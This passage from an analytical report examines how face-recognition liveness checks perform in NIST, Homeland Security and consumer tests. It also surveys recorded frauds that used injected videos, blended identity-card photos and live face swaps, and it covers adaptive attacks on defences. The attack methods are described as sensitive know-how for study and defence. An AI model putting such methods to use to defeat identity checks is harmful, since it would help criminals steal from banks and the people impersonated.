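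The best algorithm also differed from one attack to the next, and a customer normally buys only one. When set to reject 1% of genuine attempts, a leading algorithm from ID R&D accepted no ordinary photos, but it accepted 10% of type 1 attacks and 42% of types 4 and 7. An attacker who knows which product is in use will choose the prop it handles worst, so the 42% acceptance rate is a better measure of its protection than the 0% rate for photos.

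The choice of threshold matters just as much. On type 4, an algorithm from Aware could limit accepted attacks to 1% by rejecting 20% of genuine images, the best result at that setting. When it could reject only 1% of genuine images, it fell out of the top ten, which means it accepted at least 59% of the attacks.

On the same attacks, algorithms for detecting impersonation generally did better than those for detecting evasion. The best evasion detector missed 62% of type 4 attacks when set to wrongly reject 1% of genuine presentations. Ordinary protective face masks were the easiest to detect, and two algorithms from Rank One Computing detected them in all 1,209 images.

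For a small part of the data, Ngan and colleagues had both a video and a still from the same session. Many algorithms did better with the video. To let through only 1% of attacks, one HyperVerge algorithm had to reject nearly every genuine still but only 7% of genuine videos. This comparison included just 79 impersonation attacks, so 1% is less than one attack, and a single unusual video could change an algorithm's result greatly.

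The algorithms are now almost four years old. The test covered only software that judges stored colour images, so it excluded product features such as depth cameras, infrared light, flashing screens and requests to turn the head. It also excluded injection attacks. However, every attack in the test had been described publicly, so developers could have prepared for it. Ngan and colleagues do not disclose whether any of the unnamed attack types used a computed pattern.

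### Two tests by Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security tests commercial systems for checking identity online. Its tests take place at the Maryland Test Facility, which publishes the official results under aliases such as P9. The companies decide whether to reveal their aliases, and those with good results have more reason to do so.

The first test was the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, whose results vendors began to publicise in 2025. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* describes the method. Six active systems, which control the capture and may ask the user to move, checked volunteers in real time. Fifteen passive systems judged images the testers had already collected. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked vendors to aim for a 1% rate of rejecting genuine users, and set a benchmark of less than 3% for each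 error rate.

According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the test involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system accepted 88% of the attacks with screens and printouts, the cheapest props, though the median was 2%.

None of the four perfect systems met the benchmark for genuine users on every phone, and no active system met it on any phone. The active systems' rejection rates for genuine users ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, depending on the system and the phone, and were 20% for people aged 46 and over and 9% for younger adults. Of the two perfect passive systems, one missed the benchmark on all three phones. The other, from ID R&D, missed it only on the iPhone 14, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*.

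The second test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, took place in 2025, and its liveness results came out in March 2026. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, describes three classes of attack. Class A consists of printouts and screens, class B of masks and cut-out photos, and class C of attacks that need special hardware or more money. The test involved 645 volunteers and covered six active and twelve passive systems.

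Only one of the twelve passive systems, Paravision's, met the department's threshold for attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The next-best passive system accepted roughly 14% of attacks, about eight times as many as Paravision's. Of all 18 systems, only Paravision's and an active one from Idemia met every threshold.

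| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | About 0.5% |
| Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 3.4% on Android, about 6% on iPhones |

Identy.io's system stopped every attack but missed the 5% threshold for genuine users by one percentage point on iPhones (*Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation*, 2026). Paravision announced that its system beat the best active system on security, but it was comparing its system with Idemia's, not Identy.io's.

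A customer's choice between the two should depend on how many applicants are honest and how many are not. Suppose 10,000 genuine users and 100 attackers go through the check on iPhones. At the measured rates, Paravision's system would reject about 50 genuine users and accept one or two attackers, while Identy.io's would reject about 600 genuine users and accept no attackers. It could be worthwhile for a bank to recheck many genuine users to prevent one large theft, but probably not for an app that checks ages for a games site.

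The same alias refers to different companies in the two tests. P9 was ID R&D in the first test and Paravision in the second. Paravision was P8 in the first test, according to Paravision (2025). P9's attack acceptance rates of 0% in the first test and 1.7% in the second therefore belong to two different products and do not show an increase.

The tests are also poor evidence of a trend, because the vendors, thresholds and attacks differed between them. Two of 15 passive systems stopped every attack in the first test, and none of 12 did in the second. Both tests do support the finding that products on sale at the same time differ greatly in how well they stop attacks, and that some fail to stop an attack made with a sheet of paper.

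### The same products in poor light

People open bank accounts at home in the evening as well as in well-lit offices. Howard and colleagues, who include staff of the Maryland Test Facility and the Department of Homeland Security, measured how these conditions affect genuine users. They photographed 634 volunteers with three phones and ran the images through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users.

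In office light, the systems rejected 4% of genuine users on average, and a few poor systems caused most of the errors. In near darkness, the average was 14%. In good light, when volunteers took the picture themselves with an automatic capture app, it was 8%. A statistical model that allows for differences between systems and phones gives similar results, with low light multiplying the odds of rejection by about four and automatic capture roughly doubling them.

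Only one of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% of users on every phone in every condition. Another rejected nobody in office light, but in the dark it rejected 66% of users on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Testing it only on the Samsung in office light would have missed these failures.

The study included no attacks, so it gives no evidence on whether darkness helps an impostor. Darkness could help indirectly if customers keep failing the check at night and the operator loosens the threshold in response, which would let more attacks through at any time of day.

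### Impostors who resemble their victim

A liveness check does not stop impostors who show their own face. Someone with a stolen or borrowed driving licence can take a genuine selfie and hope that the matcher accepts it as the person in the licence photo. Because the selfie and the licence are both genuine, only the matcher can detect the impostor.

The second Homeland Security test measured this risk in an earlier phase, which compared selfies with identity documents from 1,632 volunteers on 16 systems. The testers compared random pairs of strangers and pairs of similar age, sex and race. For the median system, the false match rate was 11 times as high for the similar pairs as for the random pairs, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. In the first test, the difference was tenfold.

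Suppose a system accepts 1 in 10,000 random strangers and 11 times as many similar ones, or about 1 in 900. A thief who tries 100 stolen licences at random has about a 1% chance of getting past with at least one. If the thief tries 100 licences only from people of the thief's own age group, sex and race, the chance rises to about 10%. This improvement is slightly larger than the one achieved by the computed "master faces" described earlier, and it requires only sorting the licences.

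The systems again differed widely. Seven of the 16 had an acceptable false match rate for similar pairs, and three kept it below 0.01%, the department's stricter goal. One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, a rate of 0.02%, though its rate for strangers in general was below 0.01%. Paravision's system made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million impostor comparisons of all kinds.

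Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* calls the similar pairs "look-alike" impostors, which overstates how alike they were. The testers matched them only by age, sex and race, so a pair could be two white women in their forties who look nothing like each other. A criminal who searches a large collection of stolen documents for a face like their own would probably succeed more often than the elevenfold increase suggests.

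### Printed photographs against phones

In the simplest of these tests, consumer groups register a person's face on a phone, then hold up a photograph of that person to see whether the phone unlocks. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, reports that the British consumer organisation Which? has unlocked 133 of the 208 phones it has tested this way since October 2022. IET's *Face unlock systems on smartphones tricked with printed face picture* reports that in an earlier round, the testers used photographs that were not especially sharp, printed on plain paper with an office printer.

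The share of phones that failed was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Speight describes a 35% jump followed by a 13% improvement, which are relative changes. The failure rate rose by 19 percentage points and then fell by 9, so it was still higher in 2025 than in 2023.

The Dutch Consumentenbond got a similar result. A photo unlocked 92 of the 133 phones that it had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale in July 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026). By coincidence, 133 is also the number of phones fooled in the Which? tests. The Star's *It's easy to outsmart smartphones on facial recognition, test finds* (2019) reports the result of similar tests the Dutch group ran years earlier.

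| Tester | Phones tested | Unlocked with a photo |
|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond, reported in 2019 | 110 | 42 (38%) |
| Which?, first results from August 2022 | 48 | 19 (40%) |
| Which?, October 2022 to early 2026 | 208 | 133 (64%) |
| Consumentenbond, June 2023 to July 2026 | 133 | 92 (69%) |

Which? and the Consumentenbond may be counting some of the same laboratory results. The Australian consumer group CHOICE says in *How we test smartphones* that specialist laboratories in Europe carry out its phone tests, using a method agreed by consumer organisations around the world. Darlow, in *How we test mobile phones*, says that Which? also uses an independent laboratory. A news report quoted in *Smartphone Facial Recognition Test* (2019) credits the Dutch study of that time to the Consumentenbond "and its international partners". This does not prove that the two organisations share data today,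 but it is a good reason not to treat the second count as independent confirmation of the first.

The failure rate could have risen since 2019 without any maker's face unlock getting worse. The testers choose which models to buy, and each model counts once, however many people own it, so including more cheap Android phones would raise the rate. Some expensive phones also failed the Consumentenbond's tests, including Samsung's S25 Ultra, at €1,250, and an Oppo phone at €1,300.

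Phones differ mostly because of their hardware. A typical Android phone takes a flat picture with its front camera. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to measure its depth, which a sheet of paper cannot imitate. All the iPhones in these tests resisted the printed photos. Phones can also resist them without a depth camera. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use a flat picture and passed, and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series passed after the S25 range had failed.

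A photograph is an easy test, and passing it doesn't show that a phone would reject masks or photographs that the attacker has cut, bent or specially lit. Speight also doesn't report how many times the testers tried each phone. A phone that accepted a photo 5% of the time would have about a 60% chance of passing a test of ten attempts.

### What an unlocked phone gives a thief

Android's rules allow weak face unlock. Axworthy explains in *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* that Android sorts biometric systems by how often they accept a fake. Class 3, the strongest, may accept fakes at most 7% of the time. Class 1 systems accept them 20% of the time or more, and Android does not let other apps use these systems to log someone in or confirm an important action.

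Banks add their own restrictions on face recognition. At the time of Axworthy's investigation, many British banking apps, including those of Lloyds, Halifax, HSBC and TSB, accepted it only on iPhones. Nationwide required Class 2 or 3 on Android phones, and the Co-operative Bank required Class 3. NatWest ran its own liveness check rather than relying on the phone alone. A thief who unlocks one of the weaker phones with a photograph should therefore be unable to get into most banking apps the same way.

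The thief can read messages and emails, however, and use them to reset passwords for other services. Makers defend weak face unlock as a convenience. Motorola, for example, told Which? that it recommends a PIN, password or pattern for better protection. Which? accepts the feature only if the phone clearly warns users during setup that a photo may unlock it, and found that 27 Motorola and OnePlus models lacked this warning. The Consumentenbond thinks a warning is not enough and that phones should have good face recognition or none.

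Even at Class 3's 7% limit, a phone would have about a 30% chance (1 − 0.93^5) of opening at least once in five independent tries, though good systems may be far below the limit.

Axworthy also cites a voluntary standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, under which two-dimensional face recognition should not be "duped" more than once in 50,000 attempts. The limit probably applies to false matches between ordinary strangers, because a laboratory would have to present about 150,000 photographs to a phone, and have every one rejected, to show that it accepts fewer than 1 in 50,000.

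### How much a perfect score proves

The figure of 150,000 follows from a short calculation. As with repeated attempts by an attacker, n independent attacks that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability

(1 − p)^n

The highest value of p that is still compatible with a perfect score, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

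A product that stops all 60 attacks in a test could still have a true attack acceptance rate of about 5%. The laboratory needs 299 attacks without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and almost 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

NIST tested enough images to support strong claims about some attacks but not others. An algorithm that caught all 1,417 photos and screens could still have a true miss rate of up to about 0.2%. For the 207 images of silicone masks, the limit is about 1.4%. Ngan and colleagues report the uncertainty of these perfect results as zero because they estimate it by repeatedly resampling the test images, and samples drawn from a set with no misses can't contain any.

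The attacks also have to be independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the 60 attacks used six masks, each shown ten times, and each mask either always worked or never did. The test would contain only six independent trials, and the true share of masks that work could be as high as 39%. A laboratory learns more from 60 different masks than from one good mask used 60 times. However many masks it uses, it learns nothing about the kinds of attack it leaves out.

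A perfect score for genuine users needs the same caution. Before the Homeland Security test, Identy.io had scored 0% on both error rates in tests by iBeta, a commercial laboratory. With the department's volunteers, its system again accepted no attacks, but this time it rejected some genuine users. The company may have changed its software or threshold between the tests, or a broader group of people may have used the product under less favourable conditions.

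### What standards and laws require

The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, specifies how laboratories should count and report errors. It requires a separate attack acceptance rate for each kind of prop, because an average that included thousands of easy photographs could obscure a product's failure against masks. The standard sets no pass mark. The "levels" that vendors advertise come from laboratories such as iBeta, so the claim "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" is incomplete without the level, the number of attacks and both error rates.

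The ISO/IEC 30107 series, as Ngan and colleagues quote it, gives a broad definition of a presentation attack: presenting an artefact or human characteristics to the sensor so as to interfere with the system's policy. Glasses with a computed pattern fit that definition, so a laboratory may include them in its tests, but the standard does not require it to.

The presentation attack standard does not cover injection attacks, such as LiveBugger's deepfakes. A European technical specification published in 2024, CEN/TS 18099, provides a method for testing whether a product detects them. The specification is much newer than the standard, and a vendor that has passed one test may not have taken the other.

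The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes login without passwords, certifies biometric products after accredited laboratories test them with live users and with props. To pass, a product must stay under set limits for false matches, wrongly rejected users and accepted attacks. An attack counts as accepted only if it gets past both the liveness check and the matcher, which is closer to what a thief must do than getting past the liveness check alone. A certified product may still accept some attacks, and the certificate applies to the version that the laboratory tested.

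US federal agencies follow NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, last revised in 2025. The guidelines call for face matching with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, measured on ordinary strangers rather than attackers. They also cover presentation attacks and, unlike the previous edition, injected images and deepfakes. The Homeland Security tests contribute to the guidelines, including the advice to choose document checkers with error rates below 10%, which came from the first test.

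These standards, certificates and guidelines focus on props, recordings and deepfakes. None appears to require testing with computed adversarial examples, such as the patterned glasses and altered images used in research. A certificate therefore doesn't show whether a product resists such inputs.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err, and the article explicitly mentions adversarial examples. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks and prescribes no test. Technical standards are meant to supply such details.

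An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include identifying people remotely with biometrics, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The biometric category excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm a person's claimed identity. Article 15 will therefore apply to a police system that searches for faces in a crowd, but generally not to a phone's face unlock or a bank's selfie check.

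## Recorded attacks on systems in use

Criminals are not limited to the attacks that laboratories choose for product tests. In at least seven cases since 2018, courts, prosecutors or police have described how people got past a face check in use, or tried to. Four concern banks and lenders, and the others concern a tax platform, an unemployment benefit scheme and a company that issues digital signatures.

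### A prepared video instead of the camera image

In 2021 prosecutors in Shanghai described a group that had issued false invoices through a government tax platform that checked users' faces. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought high-definition portraits and personal details on an online black market. An app turned each portrait into a video in which the face nodded, blinked and opened its mouth. One suspect said that a specially prepared phone sent this video to the platform while its camera stayed off. This was an injection attack. The scheme began in 2018, four years before Li and colleagues published tests of similar videos on Chinese liveness services.

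The invoices totaled 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). The state's loss was smaller, because buyers use false invoices to overstate their costs, and the tax they avoid is only part of the invoiced amount.

Later accounts reported the value of the invoices as a loss. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reports losses of over $77 million through an "adversarial attack". AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities that took the case from ATLAS, lists it under "Adversarial Example" and gives $77 million as the amount two people collected. But the prosecutors described animated photographs, and nothing in their account suggests that anyone had optimised an image to fool the recognition model.

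袁 (2021) adds in a Shanghai newspaper report that the people involved had used the same method to help others get past face checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. The authorities held them liable for infringing citizens' personal information, so anyone counting convictions for fraud or hacking could easily miss the case. Neither report gives the number of attempts.

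### Selfies that match a forged document

When people open a bank account remotely, they supply both the selfie and the document photo that the bank compares. A thief who can forge the document can therefore make the two photos match without altering their own face.

Between October 2020 and December 2021, Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California under stolen identities, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, in *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*. A private company, ID.me, verified claimants' identities for the state. The state approved dozens of the claims, and losses came to at least $3.4 million. His prison sentence also covers a separate fraud involving business loans.

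InsuranceNewsNet's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* quotes the criminal complaint, which describes forged driving licences and photos of Jaklitsch in a curly wig. He looked the same in at least 78 claims, whatever the age or sex of the person he was impersonating. A matcher that accepted his selfie and the licence photo as the same person made no error, because both showed Jaklitsch and the false input was the licence itself. Comparing each new selfie with those of earlier applicants could have revealed one face under 78 names. An internal investigation at ID.me eventually identified him.

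Two groups in Hong Kong altered the photos on genuine identity cards that the cardholders had reported lost. The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* reports that one group blended its members' faces with the cardholders' photos and submitted the altered cards with selfies. Police arrested 22 people in October 2025. The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22* reports that 19 of the group's 23 applications to seven banks and payment platforms succeeded. In the other case, from April 2025, police said 30 of 44 recorded attempts to open accounts had succeeded, according to the South China Morning Post.

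A simple model shows why blending works. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and the blended picture's embedding lies halfway in direction between the fraudster's, a, and the cardholder's, v. Its cosine similarity to each of them is then

√( (1 + a · v) / 2 )

For two strangers, a · v is about 0, so the blend scores about 0.71 against both faces, far above the normal score between strangers. A real blend will not land exactly halfway between the faces, but it can still match both. The fraudster can then take a selfie with their own face, and the card still looks somewhat like its owner.

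The bank would notice the altered photo if it had the original, but Francis Fong Po-kiu, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the South China Morning Post that banks cannot verify every resident's face. He said a false card and a false name can pass the bank's checks if they match.

### The accounts at ABN AMRO

A man in Amsterdam used similar pictures to open accounts at ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, in other people's names. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports 46 accounts, the number given at the trial in March. The court later convicted him and put the number at 47, according to Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*. The court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000.

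The court described three methods. In the first, the man submitted a selfie that blended his face with the one on the document. In the second, he took another photo of the real holder from social media or an earlier data leak and pasted it onto the document. In the third, he put a blend of the two faces on the document. He had obtained some of the documents by advertising a flat for rent and asking interested people for a copy of their identity card or passport.

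The bank began investigating in May 2025, after finding an account opened with a woman's passport and a man's selfie. The bank's check had accepted the two pictures, although a person could see that they didn't match. If the selfie was a blend of the man's and woman's faces, that would explain the error, because such an image can score well against the woman's photo and still look like a man.

It is less clear how the pictures reached the bank. Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* quotes prosecutors as saying that false biometric data had been "injected" into a system, and says they also mentioned fake videos. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a blog post by a company that sells security training, notes that the public reports do not establish whether the man uploaded the selfies or injected them in place of the camera's feed. Knowing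 which method he used would help other banks, because an upload form that accepts any picture needs a different remedy from a camera app that has been fed false images.

### A face swap in a live video call

In August 2026 Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia. They accuse him of trying 38 times to obtain digital signature certificates, which he could have used for fraud, under the identities of more than 30 real people. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, he held a forged identity card during video calls while software replaced his face in the camera's video with the face on the card. He used coloured household lamps to imitate the shimmer of the card's security features.

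During one call the software lagged, and for about a second the swapped face disappeared and the company's security staff saw the man's real face. Because employees watched these calls, the case tested people at least as much as it tested automatic face recognition. The company had reported a series of suspicious requests, but police have not disclosed how many of the 38 attempts succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026).

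### Ready-made tools

Attackers can now buy software for injecting deepfakes into identity checks. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* describes a product aimed at the checks used by banks and cryptocurrency platforms. It swaps the face in a live video and feeds the result to the check as if it came from the camera. The false face follows the user's movements, so it can blink or turn on request. An MIT Technology Review investigation, cited in Brightside's post, found about two dozen Telegram channels selling such software, deepfake generators and stolen biometric data. iProov, which sells liveness checks, reports that attackers have also begun to target Apple devices, which until recently were largely immune to injection.

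A market for these goods doesn't prove that they work, because both the sellers and the security companies that warn about them have reason to exaggerate. But the Amsterdam case shows that individual criminals do obtain such knowledge. On the man's phone, police found a method for getting past Jumio, a commercial identity verification platform, and he had asked ChatGPT how to get around banks' checks.

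In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) sent financial institutions an alert about deepfake fraud. FinCEN reported that suspicious activity reports mentioning deepfakes had increased since 2023, often in connection with altered or invented identity documents. Its listed warning signs include a customer who uses a webcam plug-in during a live check, or who wants to switch to another means of communication because of repeated technical glitches. FinCEN asked institutions to mark such reports with a common key term. It gave no number of cases, and a suspicious activity report records a bank's suspicion, which may never have been confirmed.

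### Demonstrations on live systems

Security researchers have tried similar methods on working systems without intending to steal anything, as Li and colleagues did with four Chinese apps. The most prominent recent demonstrations are by Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, which described them on its blog WeLiveSecurity in 2026.

Moore generated the face of a person who does not exist and used it to open a real bank account. The bank's face recognition and customer checks accepted the invented person as genuine. Moore then closed the account and told the bank how he had opened it, and the bank has since blocked the method. An invented face gives an attacker an advantage over a stolen one, because no real person will find an unfamiliar account in their name and complain.

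The second demonstration took place at a busy railway station in London. Moore added himself to the watchlist of a face recognition system that the British police also use, then walked through the monitored area. Software replaced his face in the camera feed with the actor Tom Cruise's, and the system did not raise an alarm.

The swap happened in the video feed between the camera and the recogniser, where a passer-by has no control. To hide in the same way, a wanted person would have to break into the station's camera network, and somebody who could do that might find it simpler to switch a camera off. The demonstration is therefore evidence that an operator must protect the connection between camera and recogniser, but it does not show what a person could achieve with make-up, glasses or a mask.

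ESET also reports no control walk with the swap turned off. Live systems miss some people who make no effort to hide, and in Petrelli and colleagues' trial, a high camera in a hall often did. If the station's system would have missed Moore half the time without the swap, one walk without an alert would be weak evidence that the swap worked. A control matters less for the bank account, because a working check should never accept a person who does not exist. But a single success there, like the reporter's call to Lloyds, gives almost no information about the success rate.

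ATLAS contains demonstrations as well as real incidents. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a case ATLAS published in December 2025, in which iProov's own attack team used face-swap tools and virtual camera software to get past liveness checks. The team worked in a test environment, so the case shows that the method can work but not that criminals have used it on a particular bank.

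### Whether real attackers compute their inputs

In none of the seven criminal cases is anyone known to have optimised an input against a recognition model. Face-swap programs are neural networks trained with gradients, but the records contain no evidence that the fraudsters calculated which pixel changes would move a bank's similarity score.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) questions the common assumption that attackers need changes too small to see. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything, because the owner is not there to notice. Someone who wants a self-driving car to ignore a stop sign can knock the sign over. The paper was co-written by Goodfellow, whose 2014 work helped establish research on adversarial examples.

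Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) drew on experience in industry to support the claim in their title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They examined phishing pages that had given a commercial detector trouble and found simple tricks, such as blurred, cropped or missing company logos. The attackers had apparently guessed what would confuse the detector. The researchers argue that the field should also consider what resources an attack requires and which part of a system it has to defeat, though they do not deny that gradient attacks work.

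The argument comes down to a small calculation. If a success is worth G to the attacker, and a method succeeds with probability p and costs c per attempt, the expected profit per attempt is

p × G − c

A computed attack that costs Δc more than a plain one is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of success, p, by more than Δc / G, where G is the gain from a successful attack. The Hong Kong group's altered cards worked in 30 of 44 attempts, so even a perfect method would have produced only 14 more accounts. The group therefore had little reason to hire somebody who could optimise images against an unknown model.

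By the same calculation, attackers would have reason to change their methods if better checks reduced the success rate of altered cards to 2%, because a computed attack that worked 20% of the time would then open ten times as many accounts. The extra effort could also fall. Swapping a face in live video once took expertise, but criminals can now buy software that does it. If someone sold similar software for making optimised images, buyers would not need to understand the technique. The argument is therefore strong for weakly defended systems but much weaker for well-defended ones.

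Attackers can also get past a face recognition model, however accurate it is, by exploiting flaws in the surrounding software, without computing an adversarial input. Wang, Luo and Lau (2023), in *The Living Dead*, studied 18 Android software kits that add face recognition to apps. They looked for attacks that need no deepfake by examining how the kit, the app and the server work together.

ATLAS includes one computed attack on a commercial face service. MITRE's own team optimised a visual pattern on a substitute model, averaging over simulated conditions as Cohen and Sharif did for their glasses, and used the printed pattern to make the service misidentify people. PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record, *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, lists the attack as an exercise. Its copy of the wig case, in which the wearer stole millions of dollars, is *Bypassing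 ID.me Identity Verification* and is listed as an incident.

### Attacks that nobody notices

Defenders of the research can reasonably reply that successful computed attacks may be missing from the records because nobody noticed them. Several of the known frauds were discovered through something visible, such as a man's selfie with a woman's passport or a swapped face that vanished for a second. A selfie with small, computed changes would show no such visible sign.

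The absence of computed attacks from the seven known cases is good evidence against their widespread use only if they are not much harder to detect than other attacks. Suppose half of all attacks on face checks were computed. If investigators were equally likely to uncover both kinds, the probability that none of the seven known cases was computed would be 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If computed attacks were 20 times less likely to be uncovered, they would make up only 1 in 21 known cases, and the probability would be (20/21)^7, or about 71%.

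For account fraud, a factor of 20 seems too high. The picture may look normal, but using the account leaves traces. Criminals used the ABN AMRO accounts in a scheme where callers posed as bank staff, and victims lost money. When police trace such an account to a suspect, they often seize phones and computers, which can reveal the method even if the selfie does not. The Amsterdam court knew which pictures the man had blended and what he had asked a chatbot. Software for optimising images against a face model would probably have come to light too, although an investigator might not recognise it and police announcements give few technical details.

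Successful evasion is much more likely than fraud to go unrecorded. If a camera system fails to recognise a wanted person, no money goes missing, no victim complains, and the operator sees the same thing as if the person had never been there. The same applies when someone alters a photo so that a face search cannot find it. The lack of recorded cases is therefore almost no evidence of whether evasion attacks have succeeded.

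All seven cases involve facial recognition. Hidden commands to voice assistants could also go unnoticed, because an opened door or a sent message may leave no sign of the sound that caused it. The best-known public evidence on banks' voice checks still comes from journalists who tested their own accounts.

### Why the cases give no success rate

Most of the records lack the number of attempts, the number of successes or both.

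| Case | Input | Attempts | Successes | Money reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax platform, from 2018 | Video made from a photo | Unknown | Unknown | 500 million yuan in false invoices |
| California benefits, 2020–2021 | Own face in a wig, forged licence | At least 180 claims | "Dozens" | At least $3.4 million lost |
| Hong Kong loans, 2022–2023 | Face swap, stolen identity cards | Up to 90 loan applications | 4 | HK$200,000 in loans |
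| Hong Kong accounts, announced April 2025 | Altered photos on lost identity cards | 44 recorded | 30 | Over HK$1 million laundered |
| Hong Kong accounts, 2024–2025 | Blended photos on lost identity cards | 23 | 19 | HK$190 million through 18 accounts |
| ABN AMRO, convicted 2026 | Blended selfies and documents | Unknown | 47 | Over €13,000 in compensation |
| Murcia, arrest in 2026 | Live face swap, forged cards | 38 | Undisclosed | None reported |

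Even when the numbers of attempts and successes are both known, they may not show how often the face check was fooled. In the Hong Kong loan case, the first of its kind that the city's police detected, the group opened 54 bank accounts and made up to 90 loan applications, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program*. Lenders granted four of the loans, a success rate of about 4%. But the South China Morning Post reported that the group had used face-changing software in at least 20 of the applications. If all four loans were among those 20, the rate was 20%. Lenders also refuse loans because of an applicant's income or debts, so a rejected application may have passed the face check.

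The success rate first reported in the California case may also be too high. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* reported, based on the first charges, that the state had granted about 68 of 78 claims, or 87%. The rate can't be recalculated from the later total of 180 claims, because only "dozens" were said to be approved, but Jaklitsch had sought over $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million, or about 45% of that. The first charges may have covered the claims that were easiest for investigators to trace, which included a disproportionate share of the successful ones.

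Selection between groups can also inflate published success rates. If ten groups each sent a bank 44 altered identity cards, nine might open no accounts and give up, while the tenth opened 30. Police would probably investigate only the tenth group, whose success rate was 68%, although the rate across all ten was 6.8% (30 of 440). A bank that applied the published rate to its own system would overestimate each attempt's chance of success tenfold.

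Undetected successes, by contrast, make the count too low. Hong Kong's security chief told the city's legislature in 2024 that there had been three deepfake video scams since 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. Police found the first, the loan case, through their own intelligence work. Otherwise, those applications might still count as ordinary loans and refusals. Victims may also miss the use of deepfakes. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* cites a survey in which 12% of US fraud victims in 2025 had noticed the use of a deepfake or other AI. According to the survey, the true share may be higher.

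Vendors of identity checks see far more attempts than the police do, but only among their own customers and only those that their software detects. Biometric Update cites one company's figure of a 783% increase in deepfake injection attacks. An increase of that size means 8.83 times as many, which could be a rise from 12 attacks to 106 or from 12,000 to 106,000. What a vendor counts is roughly

attacks counted = attacks on its customers × share that it detects

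The count of detected attacks would also grow by 783% if the number of attacks stayed the same and a new detector raised the share detected from 10% to 88.3%. It would also grow if the vendor signed up more banks, or banks that attract more fraud. Vendors sell protection against the attacks they count, as Brightside's post also notes, so they have little reason to choose a way of counting that gives a lower figure.

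## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

If better checks stopped forged documents and ready-made face swaps, the attackers who still got through would be those who had studied the checks. A defence therefore has to withstand attackers who know how it works.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Many defences process an input before the model receives it. If C is that processing and f is the model, researchers can compute the harmful change δ in two ways:

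plain attack: maximise L( f(x + δ), y )

adaptive attack: maximise L( f(C(x + δ)), y )

In both the plain and the adaptive attack, testers then feed the altered input, x + δ, to the defended system. The plain attack simulates an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and the adaptive attack simulates one who has a copy of it.

A defence that works against a plain attack can fail against an adaptive one. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested defences on an open voice authentication model. Its equal error rate was 1.25% on ordinary recordings and 69.35% under attack. Adding random noise to every recording cut the rate under a plain attack to 3.80%, but under an adaptive attack the rate was 41.60%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Without the noise step, the recordings from the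 adaptive attack caused an error rate of only 2.40%, so the attack had exploited the defence itself.

Even an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. This test used 50 optimisation steps. Against the unprotected model, increasing the number of steps to 200 raised the error rate from 69.35% to 81.20%, so an attacker who used more steps might also do better against the defences.

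### Cleaning the input

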